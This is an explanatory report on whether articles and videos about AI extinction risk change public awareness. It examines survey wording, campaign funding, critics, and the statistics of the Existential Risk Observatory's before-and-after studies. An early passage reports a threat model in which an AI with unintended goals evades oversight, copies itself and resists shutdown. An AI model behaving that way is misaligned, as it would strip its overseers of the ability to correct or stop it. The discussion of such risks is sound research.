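# Does media about AI existential risk raise public awareness of AGI risk? Experimental evidence and its measurement problems

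## What is meant by public awareness of AI extinction risk, and who is trying to raise it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence usually means AI that goes well beyond human ability. Some people who build AI think such systems could cause human extinction, a possibility known as AI extinction risk. Since 2022, researchers and campaign groups have tried to find out whether articles, videos and talks about this risk change what the public knows and thinks.

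People who claim that AI could cause human extinction usually have one of two routes in mind, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Someone might use very capable AI to build biological weapons or wreck infrastructure. Or people might lose control of an AI with goals its makers never intended, which evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, perhaps after helping to design more powerful successors. Bengio and colleagues consider the likelihood, nature and timing of such a loss of control uncertain, and the contributors to their report disagree about how severe the risks may become.

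Nobody has a scientific way to estimate the risk. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who offers such a number is making "a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These estimates do not all concern the same event. Some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Two respondents who agree that AI is an "existential risk" may therefore have different outcomes in mind.

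The best-known public version of the claim is a May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signers.

### Five things a survey can measure

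A rise in "public awareness" could mean a change in any of five things, and one person's answers may show awareness in some of these senses but not others. Dana, an invented respondent, is a bus driver who heard a radio item about the 2023 statement and has hardly thought about it since.

| What the question measures | How it might run | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: having heard the claim | Have you heard that some scientists think AI could cause human extinction? | Yes, on the radio |
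| Salience: thinking of it unprompted | Name three things that could cause human extinction. | Nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid |
| Agreement: believing that the risk is real, or likely enough to matter | How likely is AI to cause human extinction this century? | Very unlikely |
| Concern: worrying about it | How worried are you about this? | Somewhat; she has grandchildren |
| Policy support: wanting action because of it | Should governments pause work on more powerful AI? | Yes, because her son may lose his job |

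The second question is an open question, which Dana answers in her own words and which doesn't mention AI. The others are prompted questions, which name AI for her. A researcher who asked only the open question would wrongly record Dana as unaware. Her worry is consistent with thinking extinction very unlikely, since even a small chance of losing everyone can reasonably trouble a person. Her policy answer is the easiest to misread. She is counted as supporting a pause, but her reasons have nothing to do with extinction, and a pollster would learn this only by asking for them.

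Suppose Dana now watches a ten-minute video about rogue AI and answers the same questions again. She might well write "AI" in her list of three, because the subject is fresh in her mind, and leave her other answers unchanged. The video would have raised salience, but it could not have raised awareness in the strict sense because she already knew of the claim.

Survey writers do not always separate awareness, salience and agreement. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign and research group, counts people as aware if they include AI when they list three events that they believe could cause human extinction within 100 years. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. This measure is closer to salience than to simple awareness, and it also partly measures agreement, because respondents list events they believe could cause extinction. In *Views on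 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard University, respondents said whether they agreed with the 2023 statement as worded. Agreeing that the danger should be a global priority does not indicate how likely a respondent thinks it is.

### The campaigners and their money

Barten and others founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021 to reduce extinction risks "by informing the public debate". They expected wider awareness to bring the field more talent, funding and institutes. They first measured progress by counting news articles that used the words "existential risk", and hoped to raise that number in the Netherlands by at least 25% by early 2022. They considered that publicity might cause panic, depression, passivity or politicisation, but reported finding little of this in social media responses to earlier articles. This is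 weak evidence, since people who give up hope may not post about it.

In the group's more recent argument, Barten calls low awareness a major reason why risk-reducing rules fail, and gives California's AI safety bill SB 1047 as an example. The example is awkward because the state legislature passed the bill in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The Observatory also runs experiments on whether media items raise awareness, so it has a stake in the results.

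ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, wants governments to prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI) by international agreement. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, its leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, call basic awareness the primary bottleneck. They argue that a ban would require governments to give up economic and military advantages, and that officials will do this only under pressure from many sides at once, so knowledge of the risk has to spread throughout society. They also argue that people need to know about extinction in particular, because those who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. Their evidence comes largely from more than 300 of their own meetings with lawmakers. They report that in most of these meetings, nobody had explained the risk to the lawmaker before.

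They estimate that $50 million a year would give them roughly a 10% chance of winning a ban, a figure they admit comes mostly from gut feeling. About $16 million of that would go to advertising, which they estimate would buy some 2 billion ad impressions (single showings of an ad) in the United States, compared with about 200 million so far. They guess that a person must see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. By their cautious calculation, spreading the ads evenly would reach each American adult only about three times, so they would probably target a narrower group. If they targeted a tenth of adults, each could see the ads about 30 times.

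ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". A reader who remembers the headline has become aware in the strict sense, but may still think the experts are wrong.

Much of the recent effort goes through people who already have an audience, because they can reach far more viewers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Miotti and colleagues count 14 collaborations with creators, some paid and some free.

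The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, funds creators directly. Since 2025 it has backed 30 projects through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, and in April 2026 the application form listed planned spending of $100,000 a month. It wants explainers, podcasts, newsletters and daily news channels that reach new audiences, and it requires creators to disclose the support. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) is a separate $250,000 grant to engage storytellers who will cover AI safety in mass media. The Frame Fellowship, a residential programme for creators, ran from January to March 2026 with 11 fellows. According to Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, they made more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views over eight weeks.

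These sums and counts don't measure the size of a campaign about extinction, because the organizations behind them also covered other effects of AI. Frame's fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, but workplace automation qualified. The Future of Life Institute's priorities in September 2026 included current harms and the replacement of human workers as well as loss of control. View counts also don't show what viewers took away. Hank Green, the creator behind SciShow, presented a sponsored episode but told the newspaper that he leans toward the opinion that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The episode's 1.8 million viewers could also know the claim well and doubt it.

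### Objections to the campaign

Many critics think the claim that AI poses an extinction risk is unsound. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, calls extinction by rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" that rests on dubious assumptions, and argues for putting existing harms first. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses a recent documentary of lending credibility to "baseless claims" by presenting them alongside the views of established scientists.

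Some survey evidence seems to back them. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, while the most common answer, malicious use, drew about 11%. Karanam, who reports these results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, sees them as a corrective to media hype. But a question about researchers' greatest worry can't show how many believe the risk is real. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about fraud would not be counted in the 3%.

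If the critics are right, a video spreads an error when it increases agreement with the claim, but not when it only makes viewers aware that prominent scientists make it.

Another complaint is that the warnings help the companies they seem to accuse. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives competition between nations, attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation. Serazio (2026) wrote *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and insisted it was not a marketing stunt. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a product that could end civilisation can surely handle office email, and that the warning sells the product whether or not the speaker means it to. He allows that the danger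 may also be real. Because his argument is about the message's effect, a survey experiment could in principle test it. It applies better to company staff than to ControlAI, which wants the product banned.

Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump claim more narrowly that the campaigners promote regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, though he thinks many risk being "too cozy" with them.

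Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, worries about polarisation. She thinks the money flowing to both camps has turned AI safety into something policymakers either embrace or resist, at the expense of civil rights. Miotti and colleagues instead expect agreement across parties, because almost nobody wants to die. Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, points out that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have endorsed the same declaration on AI. However, that declaration called for human control and company accountability, which a person can support without fearing extinction.

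### How researchers test a media item

The simplest test is a before-and-after study. Researchers ask people some questions, show them a video, and ask again. Suppose that 30 of 300 people name AI in an open question beforehand, and 105 do so afterwards. The share has gone from 10%, the baseline, to 35%, a rise of 25 percentage points. (Percentage points are what remains when one subtracts one percentage from another. A rise of 25 *per cent* would have taken the share only from 10% to 12.5%.)

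The video may not be the only reason people's answers changed between the two rounds of questions. The first round may have prompted them to think about the subject. They may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to find and answered accordingly, which is known as a demand effect. If days passed between the rounds, the news may also have influenced their answers.

A randomised experiment deals with most of this by adding a comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to watch the video or to join a control group, which watches something unrelated or nothing. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics and what they had already heard about the risk. Suppose 10% of each group name AI beforehand, and 35% of the viewers and 15% of the control group name it afterwards. The estimated effect of the video is 20 points, and the other 5 points of the viewers'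 25-point rise would have appeared without it. Some demand effect can remain, because people who have just watched a film about AI can more easily guess what the researchers are looking for.

Every such figure also depends on who happened to be in the sample. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it runs approximately from the lower to the upper value of

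*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

For the control group, *p* is 0.15 and *n* is 300. The square root is about 0.021, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives about 0.04, so the interval runs from 11% to 19%. If researchers drew many samples in the same way and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many people.

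A difference between two separate groups is less certain than either share alone. One adds the two quantities under the square root before taking it:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁ (1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂ (1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

With 300 people in each group, the 20-point effect has an interval from about 13 to 27, well above zero, so chance differences between the groups are a poor explanation for it. The second formula does not suit a before-and-after study, where the same people answer twice and the margin of error depends on how many changed their answer in each direction.

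Both formulas account only for chance. Barten's surveys use about 300 Americans from Prolific, an online panel of paid participants, and he reports that some of them do not take every question seriously. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct the error those answers introduce.

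## How does the survey question change the share of people counted as aware?

In the summer of 2024, about 9% of British adults named AI when a survey asked what was most likely to cause human extinction. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The surveys asked very different questions, though opinion may well have changed in those two years and may also differ between the two countries. A researcher testing a video's effect on awareness also has to choose a question, and that choice determines both the baseline share counted as aware and how much it can rise.

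None of these surveys asked people whether they had heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction, which is what awareness strictly means. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how much they have heard or read about AI, but someone can hear about chatbots every day and never hear about extinction. Researchers therefore infer awareness from answers to other questions.

### Naming causes from memory

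The 9% comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked about 1,500 adults in Great Britain, all from the Prolific panel, to list "three things that you think would be most likely to lead to" human extinction in the next 100 years. After quality checks, 1,452 people remained. The researchers then gave more weight to people from under-represented groups so that the sample matched British adults by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. Allowing for sampling error, the 9% has an interval of about 7.5% to 10.5%, which weighting usually widens somewhat. The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier used the same question format and found about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

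To turn free-text answers into percentages, Rethink Priorities drew up 20 categories, from climate change to aliens. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, assigned each answer to a category and rated the fit, and a separate pass confirmed or disputed each assignment. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and corrected them where necessary. They thought the model's sorting was very good, but kept the manual check because they had not fully tested its accuracy.

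The AI category included answers that mentioned AI, artificial intelligence or robots. A separate category included answers that mentioned technology but not AI. The Observatory's rule is nearly the same but also accepts "computers". Leaving out "technology" makes sense because the word could also mean weapons or genetic engineering. Counting "robots" is more doubtful, since it includes people who know the idea only from films and have never heard that any scientist takes it seriously. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% gave answers about chatbots and 8% gave answers that Pew classed as robots and science fiction. Most people evidently don't picture robots when they think of AI, but a question about the end of humanity may well remind them of the films.

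The rules can also miss people who worry about AI. A respondent who fears a biological weapon built with AI's help but writes "man-made virus" is counted under man-made pandemics. Someone who expects AI to set off a nuclear war may write only "nuclear war".

The limit of three answers causes a bigger problem. If everybody in a town thought AI was the fourth most likely cause of extinction, after nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, 0% of them would name AI in the survey. If a frightening news story then moved AI up one place in everybody's ranking, the figure would jump to 100%, though nobody had heard of a new danger. The same would happen if people merely stopped worrying about pandemics.

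The British results show possible signs of this crowding. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, even though the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. They were also much less likely than others to name climate change, and Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that many of them may therefore have had a space left for AI. Similarly, respondents whose ethnicity was neither white nor Asian named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics less often than white respondents did, and tended to name AI more often. The researchers suggest that a future survey should have people rate each risk separately. If Reform voters still rated AI higher than other voters did, spare spaces could not explain the difference.

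Despite these faults, the open question has an advantage over prompted ones because people can answer "AI" only if they already had the idea. The 9% is therefore a rough minimum for awareness in Britain at that time, and the true share could have been much higher.

### Choosing from a list

Pollsters can instead give respondents a list of possible causes. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adult citizens which items on a list were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and let them select up to three. YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, and Rethink Priorities compared the results with its own.

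| Cause of extinction | Named from memory, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war (2024: any weapon of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids (2024: any cosmic event) | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who chose AI from YouGov's list was almost twice the share who wrote it down in the 2024 survey, and these raw figures understate the difference. Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey filled all three spaces, whereas YouGov's percentages add up to about two choices per person. The open question should therefore have produced higher percentages for every risk, as it did for climate change, pandemics and asteroids, but it produced a lower one for AI. AI made up roughly 3% of all written answers and 8% or 9% of all choices from the list.

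A larger share of people also picked nuclear war from the list than wrote it in, probably because of how the written answers were coded. Many people wrote only "war", which Rethink Priorities put in a separate category. When it combined the two categories, they reached 75%. Something similar could have happened to AI on a smaller scale, since people who wrote "technology" might have ticked AI on a list.

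Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations, which it calls speculative, for why AI does better when it appears on a list. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it listed. Or they may think of it but not mention it because it sounds silly, until they see it on the list and feel it is an acceptable answer.

These explanations imply different levels of awareness. If the idea was new to people, some who chose it from the list were unaware of it until they read the question, and 9% is closer to the true share. If they were embarrassed to mention it, the open question missed people who already knew of the risk, and 9% is too low. A video would also introduce the idea to viewers in the first case, but make them more willing to mention it in the second.

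Embarrassment seems the weaker explanation in an anonymous online survey. Rethink Priorities' categories include alien invasion and the judgement of God, which suggests that at least some respondents were not shy. But comparing these two polls can't settle the question, because they took place about a year apart and used different panels. A proper test would randomly assign people to one format or the other within a single survey.

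### Giving a probability

Someone who writes "AI" in a list of three might think AI is almost certain to cause extinction or very unlikely to. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so roughly half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. A campaigner could cite the median as evidence of alarm and a sceptic could cite the most common answer as evidence of calm, both accurately.

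Some of the higher answers may not be estimates. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often answer 50% when they mean they don't know, much as they might say "it's fifty-fifty" in conversation. A modest number of such answers can substantially distort the results.

In a hypothetical survey, 80 people have thought about the question. Thirty of them answer 1%, 15 answer 5%, 15 answer 10% and 20 answer 20%, so their median is 5% and their mean is about 8%. Another 20 people have no idea and answer 50%. Including them makes the whole group look twice as pessimistic, because the median rises to 10% and the mean to about 17%. The most common answer is still 1%.

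Recording "no idea" as 50% could mislead a researcher who uses probabilities to test a video. A viewer who had no idea before the video and gives a considered answer of 10% afterward has learned something and formed a definite view of the risk, but the average includes that change as a 40-point drop.

### Asking how worried people are, or how large the risk is

The polls of September 2026 mostly offered answers in words, such as "very concerned", instead of numbers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September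 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

This wording sets a low bar because "could potentially" requires respondents to accept only a possibility, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. The 73% also combines people who are more concerned with those who are somewhat concerned, who may rarely think about the matter. It is also unclear what kind of danger they had in mind. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Either could in principle lead to extinction, but people thinking of fraud or cyberattacks could also choose "humans using AI".

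Two weeks earlier, a poll for Politico had asked how large the risk was. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which the newspaper describes as about two-thirds. Counting only people who saw at least a significant risk lowers the figure to 37%. "Moderate" also has no agreed meaning, so one respondent might use it for a 5% chance and another for a 40% chance.

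The two margins of error are not quite comparable. Quinnipiac's 3.5 points presumably includes an allowance for weighting, since the simple formula gives at most 2.8 points for 1,202 people. Public First's 2.2 points is exactly what the formula gives without that allowance. Neither margin covers the effect of the question's wording, which is far larger.

The Politico poll also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. About half of the respondents thought they did, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Respondents who had never heard of these warnings learned of them from the question. Prompted polls can therefore create a little of the awareness that researchers want to measure, and that awareness will show up in a study that surveys the same people again later.

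CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is a poor guide to awareness of extinction risk because the question also covers smaller harms, such as an AI crashing a car or emptying a bank account.

Concern scales have one clear advantage over a list of three, because people can say they are worried about AI without giving up a space they would have used for climate change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. The Politico poll found a difference in the same direction, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. If American liberals are also more likely to name climate change, as left-leaning voters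 in Britain were, an open question could hide part of this difference or even reverse it.

### Agreeing with a statement

Another method is to show people a statement and ask whether they agree, as the Harvard survey did with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. That statement assumes there is a risk to mitigate and places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so anyone who favours preventing catastrophes has an easy reason to agree. Some people also tend to agree with any statement a survey shows them.

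A pollster can reduce that last problem by naming both possible answers. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asks the British public whether this is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". A person who puts the chance at 2% could still honestly choose either, because "realistic" can mean possible or likely.

### Why the figures do not contradict one another

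Differences in date and country may not fully explain the gap between 9% and 73%, because a similar gap appears when the same people answer two questions in one sitting. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues.

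According to The Argument, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and did list AI. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who listed AI did not call extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. A researcher who used the top-issues question to track awareness of extinction risk would therefore miss most of the people who believe in the risk and count many who don't.

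The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The question format probably contributes too, because a voter who can give only two answers and is struggling with rent and medical bills may leave out AI, however likely she thinks extinction is.

Dana, the bus driver from the previous section, can hold the same opinions and still produce different results depending on the survey question. She is somewhat worried about AI, but she thinks extinction is very unlikely and leaves AI out of her list of three.

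| Question | Who answered | Result | Would Dana be in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI one of your top two issues? (The Argument) | 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% | No |
| Name three likely causes of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 1,452 British adults, 2024 | 9% | No |
| Pick up to three causes from a list (YouGov) | British public, 2023 | 17% | No |
| Is extinction because of AI likely? (The Argument) | 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% | No |
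| How large is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? (Politico) | 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate | Probably not |
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac) | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | 73% concerned | Yes |

Dana knows the claim, but only the Quinnipiac question would count her as aware, and it would do so because she worries. A neighbour who puts the chance of extinction at 15%, the median in Rethink Priorities' American survey, would probably answer differently. He might well call the risk moderate and say he was concerned, but he would not call extinction likely, and he would list AI among three dangers only if he thought of fewer than three others first. Millions of people like these two could produce a low figure on the open question and a high one on the concern question without contradicting themselves.

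The same video can therefore appear to have a large or small effect depending on the survey question. If 9% of people name AI before watching, that share can rise by up to 91 points, and viewers only have to remember the video's topic to be counted. If 73% are already concerned, the share can rise by at most 27 points, and the video would have to worry people who were still unconcerned after years of news coverage.

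## What did the before-and-after studies find, and how much of the change was due to the media?

The Existential Risk Observatory was the first group to measure how a single article or video about AI extinction risk affects the people who see it. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the group in December 2022, and the group ran seven more in April 2023. Each survey tested one article or video on 50 people, and typically about two-fifths of them counted as more aware afterwards.

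None of the seventeen before-and-after studies had a control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without the media. The figures still allow some estimates, including how much of the change could be due to careless answers.

### Ten items in December 2022

Seven of the first ten items were in English: a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, a video of warnings by Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox and The Washington Post. The other three were articles from the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw. All 500 participants came from Prolific and lived in the United States or the Netherlands.

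Georgiadis used two main measures: the open question about three possible causes of extinction, and a question asking for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction within 100 years. In *Paper Summary*, Barten, posting as Otto (2023), reports that 26% to 64% of participants became more aware by the first measure, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. The mean probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

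Videos raised the probability by about 4.8 points more than articles did. If the two formats worked equally well, a gap that large would turn up in fewer than one in 100 such studies. However, that calculation is based on the 500 participants, while a claim about formats also depends on how many videos and articles were tested, and there were only three videos and seven articles. The videos also had different speakers and made different arguments from the articles. All three Dutch items were articles, so the gap may partly reflect country unless the analysis adjusted for it. A better test would have some people watch a talk and others read its transcript.

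The CNN report did especially well, and readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller suggested that viewers respected Hawking as a genius and did not see him as politically divisive. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the author James Barrat. Kraus thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the result. The study included only one video of this kind, so it can't show which explanation is right.

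Women's estimates also rose 4.3 points more than men's, and those of people with a bachelor's degree rose 3 points more than those of people with other levels of education. These differences could skew the average because Prolific's users are not typical. Peter Wildeford, another commenter, warned that they are quite liberal and quite educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The bias from education is probably small, since a sample with 20 percentage points too many graduates would overstate the average rise by only about 0.6 points (20% of 3). The summary gives no similar figure for politics.

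### How the Observatory scored a change

Georgiadis counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list, or if they had already listed it and moved it up, so the 40% is not the share who named AI afterwards minus the share who named it before. On the probability question, she counted any rise, so a change from 10% to 11% counted as much as one from 10% to 90%. She counted a fall as no effect.

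Vasco Grilo objected that this rule hides negative effects and ignores the size of a change, and suggested comparing the means before and after. Otto replied that the full paper did examine changes in the mean, but conceded that its methodology section should have made this clearer. Grilo's objection does not apply to the rise from 13.5% to 20.3%, because those figures are means, which falls would lower.

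Because the scoring rule ignores falls, it can count random changes in people's answers as increased awareness. Suppose that 100 people estimate the chance of extinction from AI before and after watching a film about gardening. Seventy give the same answer both times. The other 30 have no firm opinion and give a different number the second time, 15 of them higher and 15 lower by similar amounts. The mean stays about the same and nobody has learned anything about AI, but the rule would still count 15% of them as more aware.

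Some real participants do answer this carelessly. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that some answers in its surveys obviously contradict one another. It also found that many people asked for a probability "would just give a number (sometimes high)", even if they did not see the risk at all.

Random changes in people's answers could affect the open question much less, because so few people named AI in the first place. Rethink Priorities puts the Observatory's starting figures at about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people, or about 8% of the 500 participants. If people changed their lists at random and AI became no more popular overall, everyone who added AI would be balanced by someone who dropped it, and only 8% had it to drop. Anyone who kept AI and moved it up would also belong to that 8%. Random changes of this kind could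 therefore make at most about 8% of participants count as more aware, and the Observatory found 40%.

By the same arithmetic, at most 8% of participants could have moved AI up from a lower place. The rest of the 40%, at least 32% of participants, left AI off their first list and wrote it on their second. Most of them did so for some reason other than carelessness.

### Seven items in April 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 350 Americans in its second round, again with 50 for each item. It added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10, and questions about a moratorium on AI development. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and at least 80% of participants in every survey had heard of it.

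| Item | Counted as more aware (list of three) | Rise in mean probability | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with the New York University professor Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a shutdown of AI | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
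| Time, by Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, on uncontrollable AI | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on a warning from an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response to concerns about AI | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that items from reputable outlets work better. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time. For Fox News, the figure was 55% in the survey on its article and 62% in the survey on its video.

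But 50 people are too few to rank outlets. For a result of 40%, the formula for a single share gives

0.40 ± 1.96 × √( 0.40 × 0.60 / 50 ) = 0.40 ± 0.14

so the interval runs from 26% to 54%. The margin for a difference between two items is wider still, at about 19 or 20 points. The Economist's lead of 4 points over CNN, CNBC and Yudkowsky's article therefore means nothing. The gap of 18 points between those three and either Fox item falls just short of the margin. The Economist's lead of 22 points over Fox just exceeds it, but seven items allow 21 possible comparisons, and the largest of 21 gaps will often look impressive by luck.

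Combining surveys gives a firmer result. The four best items together scored 49% among 200 people, while the two Fox items scored about 30% among 100, a difference of 19 points, give or take 11. The Fox items probably did score lower as a pair, although grouping the items by their results somewhat favors the Observatory's theory. The difference is clearer in the December round, where the best item scored 64% and the worst 26%. That gap of 38 points, give or take 18, is too large to dismiss as chance, even though ten items allow 45 comparisons. Media items do seem to differ in how often they lead people to name AI.

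Trust is only one possible reason for Fox's low scores. The items also differed in content, and a video about how the White House responded to concerns may have said less about extinction than a video or article about AI going rogue. If Prolific's users in April 2023 were as liberal as Wildeford described, many would have distrusted Fox, and a conservative sample might have ranked the outlets differently. A researcher could separate trust from content by showing everyone the same article and changing only the name of the outlet.

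The answers to the probability question also fit the theory poorly. The Fox video raised the mean about as much as The Economist did, and the two Time articles, from a single trusted magazine, produced the largest rise and one of the smallest. The Observatory acknowledged the conflict and noted that the median had moved relatively little for the Fox video, suggesting that people who trust Fox may have changed their estimates a great deal. A few careless answers would produce the same pattern. If four people in 50 changed their answer from 0% to 100% and nobody else changed theirs, the mean would rise by 8 points and the median would probably stay the same.

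Even the 7-point gap between the two Time articles could be due to chance. The margin of error depends on how much individual changes varied. If we assume a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 8 points, which is larger than the gap.

The Observatory also combined the 14 items it had tested on Americans and compared their lengths with their results. Longer articles tended to make more people count as aware, and longer videos did so to a smaller degree. But the Washington Post article did much worse than the Salon article, which was about as long, and the CNN video about Hawking did far better than its length would predict. The Observatory called for more data before drawing a firm conclusion. Length is also hard to separate from content, since a writer with more space can explain how an AI might kill people. Cutting one article to several lengths would be a better test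 than comparing different articles.

Barten, the Observatory's founder, wrote one of the two Time articles, so the group was testing its own work. It did report that this article tied for last on probability. In a later appeal for funding, Barten cites only results from the open question. He gives the group's articles a "conversion rate" of 34% to 50%, which he describes as the share of readers who newly connect AI to human extinction, and says about half of the effect lasts. He estimates that $35,000 would pay for about two leading media pieces and ten supporting ones.

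A funder should be cautious about these rates. With 50 people per item, 34% and 50% are too close to tell apart. The rates can also include people who had already listed AI and only ranked it higher afterward. Most importantly, the participants had agreed to read an article for a paid survey, whereas a magazine reader may stop after two paragraphs.

### Asking people how much they have changed

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson did not survey participants before they read. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked whether the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks, such as loss of control or human extinction. Eighty participants came from Prolific, and 20 were his friends and family. Participants took about three minutes on average to read the text and answer the questions.

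Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, 19% reported no change and 2% said they were less concerned. On a similar question, 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation of AI. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, calls it a "definitive finding" that short texts can influence concern.

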